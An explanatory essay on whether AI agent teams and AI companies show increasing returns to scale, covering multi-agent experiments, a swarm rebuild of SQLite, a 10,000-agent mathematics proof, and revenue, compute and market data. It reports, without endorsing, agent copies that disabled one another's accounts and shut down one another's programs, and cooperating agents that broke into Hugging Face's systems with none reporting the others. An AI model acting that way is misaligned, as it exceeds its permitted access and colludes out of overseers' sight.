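Early versions of the system wasted effort through poor delegation, a problem familiar to human managers. The lead agent sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. When it vaguely told subagents to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then told the lead agent how many subagents each kind of question needed and how to write clearer instructions. Anthropic still advised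 against using agent teams for work with many dependencies between agents, which at the time included most programming.

### Forty-five agents and a forum

A later comparison comes closer to measuring returns to scale, because its measure was confirmed software faults instead of test scores. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that searched 15 open-source projects for security faults. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which faults were real and new. Anthropic compared this swarm with agents that each searched an assigned section of the code without contact with the others.

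The swarm found about three times as many faults per token as the independent agents. But Anthropic had told the independent agents to look in the core code, and roughly half of the swarm's findings lay outside it. Within the core code, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per fault. Much of the swarm's advantage therefore seems to have come from being free to choose where to search. Independent agents with the same freedom might have done as well, or they might all have searched the same places.

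The two methods had only 12 findings in common, which is less than 5% of the swarm's 266 but more than half of the independent agents' 21. Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary, but the swarm added far more to the independent search (254 findings) than the independent search added to the swarm (9).

The swarm kept finding faults at a roughly constant rate, so running the same team for longer had roughly constant returns. Anthropic tried only one team size, however, so the comparison can't show whether output per unit of cost would rise or fall with more agents. The swarm found 266 faults when it ran on Claude Mythos Preview and 41 on Claude Opus 4.8, although the two runs may not have used the same number of tokens.

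### When one agent's work depends on another's

An agent that misses a fault does not make the search harder for the others. Anthropic also gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, a job in which mistakes could spread. The agents worked on shared code, and each proposed changes that then had to be merged into the main version.

As the teams grew, a smaller share of their proposed changes reached the main version. The drop was steep for two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Teams of 80 agents running on these models proposed 876 and 980 changes but merged few of them, because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. If a team grows eightfold and its merged share falls to an eighth of what it was, it merges no more changes than before unless each agent also proposes more.

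Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their work. Appointing one agent as chief executive, or assigning roles such as artistic director and play tester, made little difference.

All the games were bad, whatever the team size. They had baffling controls and did not run at a playable speed. Measured by merged changes, output per unit of cost probably fell as teams of the older models grew. The experiment does not show how team size affects the cost of producing a game worth playing.

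Another of Anthropic's experiments tested whether copies of one model share goals. Three copies had to rewrite the same program, but Anthropic told each to use a different programming language and did not mention the other copies. The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, so they disabled one another's accounts and shut down one another's programs. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one copy locking out the others or did not end. Having identical weights did not prevent a conflict that the instructions had created, though better models resolved it more often.

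Copies can also interfere with one another because they are similar. In an early run of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their separate versions of the code the same name. In a different test, agents competing for limited computing capacity all flooded the system with requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Anthropic adds that an agent uses about as many tokens to pass on context as to act on it. People, by contrast, can often explain in ten minutes a job that will take a colleague a week. If explaining a job takes an agent as many tokens as doing it, delegating the job doubles the tokens used, and the company gains only if it needs the result sooner or the second agent does the job better.

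### Rebuilding a database

In mid-2026, Cursor, the maker of the AI code editor, asked its agents to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program. According to Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, the agents had the program's 835-page manual but no access to its code, its tests or the internet. The job had many dependencies, and planner agents repeatedly split it into smaller pieces until worker agents could carry them out.

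Cursor ran the job with an old and a new version of its swarm, using the same models and the same time limit. It then checked the resulting databases against a collection of millions of queries with known answers. After four hours, the new swarms passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models. The old swarms passed between 11% and 77%. All the new swarms eventually passed 100%.

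The runs with xAI's Grok 4.5 differed most.

| | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Changes saved in the first two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Conflicts between changes | more than 70,000 | fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54 | 9 |
| Test result | stopped within two hours | 80% after four hours |

The old swarm was mostly creating conflicts, but measuring output by the number of changes, as several studies of open-source projects did, would have made it look about 70 times as productive.

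Most of Cursor's fixes have counterparts in human organisations. Pairs of planners, unaware of each other, had been building the same component in different ways, so Cursor required planners to ensure that no two branches of the project decided the same question. The Western Railroad did something similar after its collision in 1841.

Some files became bloated because many agents each added a little code and none had the job of keeping the file short. In the old Grok run, 1,173 agents edited the most contested file. An expenses form grows in the same way if every department adds a question and nobody removes any. Workers can now flag such a file, and the system then blocks further changes until an outside agent has split it.

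Agents were also reluctant to change core code, even when it was plainly wrong for the job. Lin thinks they learned this caution from working on code that belonged to people. Employees similarly work around an outdated rule when changing it is somebody else's responsibility. Cursor now lets an agent change core code if it leaves a note explaining why. Any code that relied on the old version then fails to build, and the agent fixing it finds the note.

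To stop errors from accumulating, Cursor added several kinds of reviewer. Some saw everything the worker had done, others saw only the result, and some ran on different models. No single kind caught every mistake, but they tended to miss different ones. The experiments on correlated copies would suggest the same remedy. Lin says that reviewing cost much less than the work under review.

These problems arose because each agent knew only part of what the others were doing, as the theory predicts for an organisation with shared goals but limited attention. None of them required selfish agents. Lin suspects that dividing the work helps more because each agent can concentrate than because agents can work in parallel. A planner's context never fills up with code, and a worker doesn't have to keep the whole plan in its context.

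The choice of models changed the cost far more than the final result. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in both roles, the new swarm cost $10,565. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as the workers, it cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers. Both databases eventually passed every test, so the mixed team achieved the same test results for about an eighth of the cost. With a stronger planner, Claude Fable 5, the workers used several times as many tokens and the whole run cost substantially more.

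These savings came from better organisation and cheaper labour. Lin does not compare swarms of different sizes, so the report can't show whether output per dollar rose or fell as Cursor added agents.

### Training agents to work together

Cursor and Anthropic made many of these repairs by writing new instructions for their agents. Epoch AI argued in August 2025 that developers would soon replace such instructions with training. Users used to get better answers by telling models to think step by step, but developers later trained models to do so without being told. In the same way, a model could learn through practice how many helpers to start, how to divide a job and what to do when two helpers disagree.

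Epoch AI also describes one way a team could need less computation than a single agent. A model refers back to everything in its context for each new token it writes. Suppose a job has five separate tasks of 10,000 tokens each. If one agent does them in turn, each token refers back to about 25,000 others on average, compared with about 5,000 if five agents do one task each. This reduces only part of the computation, and the saving comes from splitting up the tasks rather than from the size of the team. Giving 25 such tasks to 25 agents still takes five times as much computation as giving five tasks to five agents. The saving also disappears if every agent's context must include what the others are doing. Epoch AI believes that most economically valuable work can be divided without much shared context, but accepts that this is an open question.

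The Chinese company Moonshot used such training for its Kimi K2.5 model, released in January 2026. Through reinforcement learning, a coordinating agent learned when to start helpers, and it could direct up to 100 of them. Moonshot found that coordinators tended to fall back on doing everything themselves, so it rewarded them for starting helpers early in training and later phased the reward out. Imas and colleagues report a related problem at OpenAI, where agents trained together easily settled into working independently instead of dividing the job.

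Moonshot reported that the swarm finished jobs up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent and raised the BrowseComp score from 60.6% to 78.4%. However, a single agent scored 74.9% when it could clear out its context as it filled up, so about four fifths of the improvement did not require a team. Moonshot's speed and quality figures do not include the total cost of the helpers, so we can't tell from them whether output per unit of cost rose. Even a swarm that is 4.5 times as fast costs more than a single agent if it keeps more than 4.5 agents busy on average.

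### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest team in these reports solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, found by an internal AI system, that the equations for the motion of fluids can break down in finite time. In *Noam Brown* (2026), an interview with Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, Patel reports that the effort used 10,000 agents and 130 billion tokens over 88 hours, or 13 million tokens per agent. A single agent working at the same speed would have needed about a century to produce all 130 billion tokens.

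OpenAI gave these agents very little fixed structure. According to Brown, in a Chinese translation of the interview (林, 2026, *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说：1 万个 Agent 解出世界级难题，多 Agent 贡献不到 10%*), any agent could send a message straight into another's context, and the agents worked out for themselves how to use this. They formed a hierarchy, including something like middle managers. Brown adds that OpenAI gave some guidance on sensible ways to communicate, and that the model had been trained on a great deal of text about human organisations. The hierarchy is therefore weak evidence that any large group of agents would need one.

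Brown gives almost all the credit for the proof to the model, and less than 10% to the use of many agents. Brown was talking about this one proof, though Imas and colleagues apply the figure to recent frontier breakthroughs in general. The figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, because OpenAI had not tried the problem with a single agent. Brown argues that 10,000 copies of a weaker model would not have found the proof. That could be true even if one copy of the stronger model would also have failed.

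The best figures on cost come from much smaller teams. Brown says that on some tests, four agents finished in half the time of one, at twice the cost. Output per unit of cost therefore fell by half, as it did for Ord's swarm of four. Sixteen agents followed a similar pattern but were slightly less efficient. Brown calls the speed-up slightly less than linear, which makes sense if speed is compared with cost, but it grew only as the square root of the number of agents.

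If the same relationship had held up to 10,000 agents, the team would have been 100 times as fast as one agent. A single agent could have found the proof in about a year, using 1% of the tokens. If larger teams were much better at dividing up the work, one agent would have needed far longer, and the team would have wasted far fewer tokens. Brown said that OpenAI lacked good science on teams of this size, and that testing them thoroughly would cost too much. OpenAI would instead have to study teams of 64, 128 and 256 agents and look for a trend.

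The answer will also depend on the type of work. Brown expects web research to divide extremely well among agents and mathematics fairly well, but doubts that 10,000 agents would write a better novel than a few. A company may still choose a large team that produces less per dollar, because a result this week can be worth much more than the same result next year.

Training agents to cooperate may also make them harder to control. Brown says OpenAI deliberately trained the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems to be highly cooperative with one another. None of the agents reported what the others were doing. Brown blames the model's goals rather than the use of many agents, because reporting the others would have earned an agent no reward and would have interfered with the reward it was pursuing. An owner who relies on some agents to check the others therefore has to reward them for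 reporting problems as well as for working together.

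## AI companies and AI-using firms in the market data

Hardly any AI companies have published what agent teams of different sizes cost and produce, but their accounts show each company's total spending and revenue. If AI brings superlinear returns, the largest developer should increase its lead over its rivals, and a developer's revenue should grow faster than its spending on compute. Large firms that use AI should also gain more from it than small ones. The data only partly match these predictions, and causes other than superlinear returns could explain the matches.

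### Revenue and compute

Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year. Sacra, which researches private companies, calculates that Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its compute and infrastructure costs in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 times in the third.

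OpenAI is still a private company, so its figures are less complete. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts its 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later.

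The table shows the exponents calculated from these figures, with compute spending as the input and revenue as the output. The yearly rows are based on the assumption that compute spending grew at Epoch AI's trend rates.

| Company and period | Revenue | Compute spending | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | × 12.3 | about × 4 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic, second to third quarter of 2026 | × 1.47 | × 1.77 | 0.67 |
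| OpenAI, August 2025 to August 2026 | about × 3.1 | about × 3 | 1.0 |

Anthropic's returns to scale look strongly superlinear over the full year but sublinear over the last quarter. The company can't have changed that much in three months, so the exponents must be measuring something besides scale.

One cause is the price of compute. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's statement that compute rented at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long contracts. This short-term compute cost $5.0 billion, about half of the quarter's compute spending. If Anthropic rented none of it in the second quarter, and each unit cost more than about 1.5 times the long-contract price, then revenue grew faster than the amount of compute and the exponent was above 1. Anthropic also lost about $600 million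 of revenue to price cuts and discounts. Adding that back raises the exponent from 0.67 to 0.73.

Demand matters even more. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. You and Bye distinguish two sources of such growth: technical progress and diffusion, in which more people start using what already exists. They expect revenue would keep growing for a while as use spread, even if models stopped improving tomorrow.

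Revenue can also jump when a model becomes good enough for a new kind of work. GPT-3 earned OpenAI tens of millions of dollars a year at most. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised its annualised revenue to $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. Coding agents may have crossed a similar threshold in late 2025, according to You and Bye. An exponent measured across such a jump will be high, and one measured over the following period will probably be lower, even if returns to scale stay the same.

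Revenue also pays for compute. If a developer always spent 60% of its revenue on compute, revenue and compute would grow by the same factor, and the measured exponent would be 1 whatever the true returns were. Some compute also goes into training models that will earn money only later, so a fast-growing developer looks less efficient than it is.

Comparing two companies in the same quarter avoids some of these problems. 中财网's *OpenAI收入增长停滞 Anthropic展现盈利潜力* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, puts OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at $10 billion. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts OpenAI's operating loss at $13.5 billion, which implies costs of about $23.5 billion. Anthropic's costs were $17.5 billion. OpenAI therefore spent about a third more than Anthropic and had about 40% less revenue.

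That is the opposite of what superlinear returns predict, but the companies differ in more than size. OpenAI has a huge number of free users, while Anthropic sells mostly to businesses. They also report revenue differently. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* points out that Anthropic reports revenue gross, while others report it net. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use a model and the provider keeps $25, the developer's revenue is $100 if reported gross and $75 if reported net.

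### A lead that changed hands

Anthropic overtook the larger of the two companies within eight months. You and Bye's figures put the two companies' combined annualised revenue at about $30 billion at the end of 2025, of which Anthropic had $9 billion, or 30%. By August 2026 Anthropic had about $65 billion out of $105 billion, or 62%. By contrast, in Forethought's model of countries with accelerating growth, a leader that starts with 60% keeps increasing its share.

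OpenAI's revenue growth has since stalled, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. The report put annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below OpenAI's own target. Companies calculate these annualised figures informally, by taking revenue over a recent period, which can be as short as a day, and extending it to a full year.

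Surveys of business customers show an earlier shift in the same direction. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025. Anthropic's share rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. Forlini adds that Google has gained more ground since late November 2026, according to OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

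These changes are evidence against large returns to size, but not against small ones. With an exponent of 1.05, a developer twice as large as its rival would get only 3.5% more from each unit of input, an advantage that one popular coding product could easily outweigh.

Falling prices also make a lead hard to exploit. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of matching GPT-3.5 on a standard test fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Epoch AI more recently estimated that the price of a fixed level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, which is equivalent to a drop of 33% to 44% every three months.

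The best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was also roughly three months behind the best closed models in December 2026, by Sebastian Raschka's calculation from benchmark scores. A developer that charges a lot for a new model therefore has little time before many suppliers can offer something similar. It may still keep some customers because they value its support or have built their work around its tools, and benchmark scores may miss differences that matter to them.

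If AI progress speeds up, the leading model's advantage in ability could grow even if followers stay the same number of months behind. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every seven months, a model three months behind can complete tasks about 74% as long as the leader's. If it doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's recent data suggest, the figure falls to about 56%.

### Few sellers without a lasting leader

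Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, which may look like a sign of superlinear returns. Large fixed costs are enough to explain it. In a standard model of competition, buyers spend a total of S a year and n identical sellers share the market. Each seller earns S/n² before fixed costs, because more sellers mean both smaller shares and lower prices. Sellers enter until this profit only just covers the fixed cost F, so

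n = √(S/F).

If buyers spend $160 billion and a competitive model costs $10 billion a year to develop, the market has room for four sellers. If spending grows to $640 billion and the cost of a model stays the same, it has room for eight. But if the four sellers respond by each spending $40 billion on a better model, there is still room for only four. The economist John Sutton described this pattern, which can keep an industry concentrated however large its market becomes, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991).

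The formula gives the number of sellers but not which companies they are. Each generation of models needs new spending, and a company that trained the best model last year may well train only the second best this year. Video game consoles are also expensive to develop, and only a few companies make them, but the lead has passed back and forth between Nintendo and Sony.

This could change if AI research became self-reinforcing inside one company. Rijo reports that Anthropic warns in its filing that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". As with the countries Forethought discusses, Anthropic's lead would then grow only if rivals could not copy the results or reach the same point at about the same time.

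### Counting ties between companies

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, studied concentration across the whole industry. They started from 36 developers of large models and collected about 13,000 news articles, press releases and company blog posts about them, dated from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract the relationships each document described, such as investments, partnerships and chip sales.

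They then calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares. Economists normally apply it to shares of sales. If three companies have 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.38. A monopoly scores 1. Cen and colleagues found 0.054 for compute and hardware, equivalent to about 18 companies of equal size, and 0.036 for models, equivalent to about 28.

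These figures are based on each company's share of documented relationships. They would be very low for market shares, since American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 0.18. A start-up that announces ten small partnerships has ten times as many ties as a chip maker that sells $50 billion of chips to one customer. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration. They also acknowledge that their search covers large developers best, and famous companies get more press coverage anyway.

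The trend is also hard to interpret. Cen and colleagues report that ties across the whole network became more unequal after 2023 and that the best-connected tenth of companies held a growing share of them. They do not report separate trends for hardware and models. They also list the reciprocal of the index among the rising measures, which would mean that the index was falling. Inequality can rise while the index falls if many small companies join the network, because newcomers with few ties make the network more unequal but also reduce the share held by each of the most connected companies.

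Even a perfect measure of concentration wouldn't establish whether returns to scale are increasing. An industry with constant returns can still produce very large firms, as in the earlier example of firms growing and shrinking at random.

### Firms that use AI

Most evidence on how technology changes firm size predates language models. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, who predict larger, more centralised firms, draw on the history of American retail. From 1987 a satellite network let staff at Walmart's headquarters see what each shop was selling and decide what it should stock. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of American retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research across industries showing that firms that invest heavily in information technology grow larger, mainly in sales rather than staff numbers.

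This evidence fits their prediction but doesn't test it for AI, which they leave to future research. It is also more about whether local managers can make decisions than about how many layers of managers a firm has. For example, a chain could take every decision away from its shop managers and still keep all its regional managers.

The best-known study of earlier AI is *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (2024) by Tania Babina and colleagues, who used CVs and job advertisements to measure how many AI specialists American firms employed between 2010 and 2018. A one-standard-deviation rise in the share of AI specialists in a firm's workforce was associated with extra growth of about 20% in sales and 18% in employment. The growth came mostly from new products, and the largest firms gained most.

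The findings of Babina and colleagues support the idea that AI helps large firms grow larger, but not that it makes them more productive as they grow. They found no clear gain in productivity. If sales rise by 20% and employment by 18%, for example, sales per worker rise by less than 2%. Successful firms might hire AI specialists because they are already growing. To reduce this problem, the study used differences in firms' access to graduates from universities with strong AI research.

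Adopting AI can lower productivity at first. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (Kristina McElheran and colleagues, 2025) found that manufacturers' performance fell in the short run as they reorganised their work, especially at older businesses. Among firms that survived, earlier adopters later grew faster. A comparison of adopters with other firms could therefore show a loss after one year and a gain after five, and part of that gain could come from failed firms dropping out of the data.

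More recent surveys cover firms that use language models. *Firm Data on AI* (Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues, 2026) found a gain of about 4% in output per worker among European firms, with larger gains in medium and large firms than in small ones.

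The European result most closely matches the prediction that larger firms gain more. But it may only reflect economies of scale, because a larger firm can spread the cost of adapting a model to its records over more employees. Larger firms may also have had better records and more technical staff before they adopted AI.

Large firms are more likely to use AI. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 17% of small firms, 30% of medium ones and 55% of large ones used it in 2025. But a firm usually counts as a user if any part of it uses AI. Suppose every group of ten workers has a 2% chance of using AI, whatever firm it belongs to. A firm with ten workers then has a 2% chance of counting as a user, and a firm with 1,000 workers has an 87% chance. Adoption would rise steeply with firm size even if workers in large firms were no more likely to use AI and gained no more from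 it.

### Two employees and $1.8 billion

A firm can also use AI to stay very small. Medvi, an American company that sells weight-loss drugs online, reportedly expected revenue of about $1.8 billion in 2026 with two employees, or about $900 million per employee.

The count of two leaves out most of the people who do the work, because Medvi relies on other companies for doctors, pharmacies and delivery. If Medvi paid those companies $1.5 billion, and they employed one person for every $500,000 they received, including their 3,000 employees would reduce revenue per person from $900 million to about $600,000.

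Medvi may still show that AI lets very few people run a large business. But in Coase's terms, it bought from the market instead of organising the work itself, so it is a better example of AI making firms smaller than of AI making large firms more efficient. Data from one company at one size also can't be used to estimate a scaling exponent. Chatterji and colleagues doubt that such companies can keep large profits, because anyone else can use the same AI to compete.

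Revenue per employee is misleading even when a firm has no contractors, because AI moves spending from wages to compute. Suppose a firm with revenue of $12 million employs 100 people at $100,000 each, then replaces 90 of them with AI that costs $10 million a year. If its revenue stays the same, its revenue per employee rises from $120,000 to $1.2 million, even though its total spending on wages and AI rises from $10 million to $11 million.

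| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 100 | 10 |
| Wages | $10 million | $1 million |
| Compute | none | $10 million |
| Revenue per employee | $120,000 | $1.2 million |
| Revenue per dollar of cost | $1.20 | $1.09 |

Revenue per employee has risen tenfold, but the firm has become less efficient. The measure is especially poor for AI developers because it leaves out compute, which made up more than half of Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter of 2026.

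Counting all costs avoids this mistake. Nolan reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out share-based pay and charitable charges, fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third. Its adjusted costs therefore grew by about 54% while revenue grew by 47%, which gives an exponent of about 0.9. Anthropic expects to replace its short-term compute with cheaper capacity of its own. That could raise the exponent above 1 even if its AI systems worked together no better than before.
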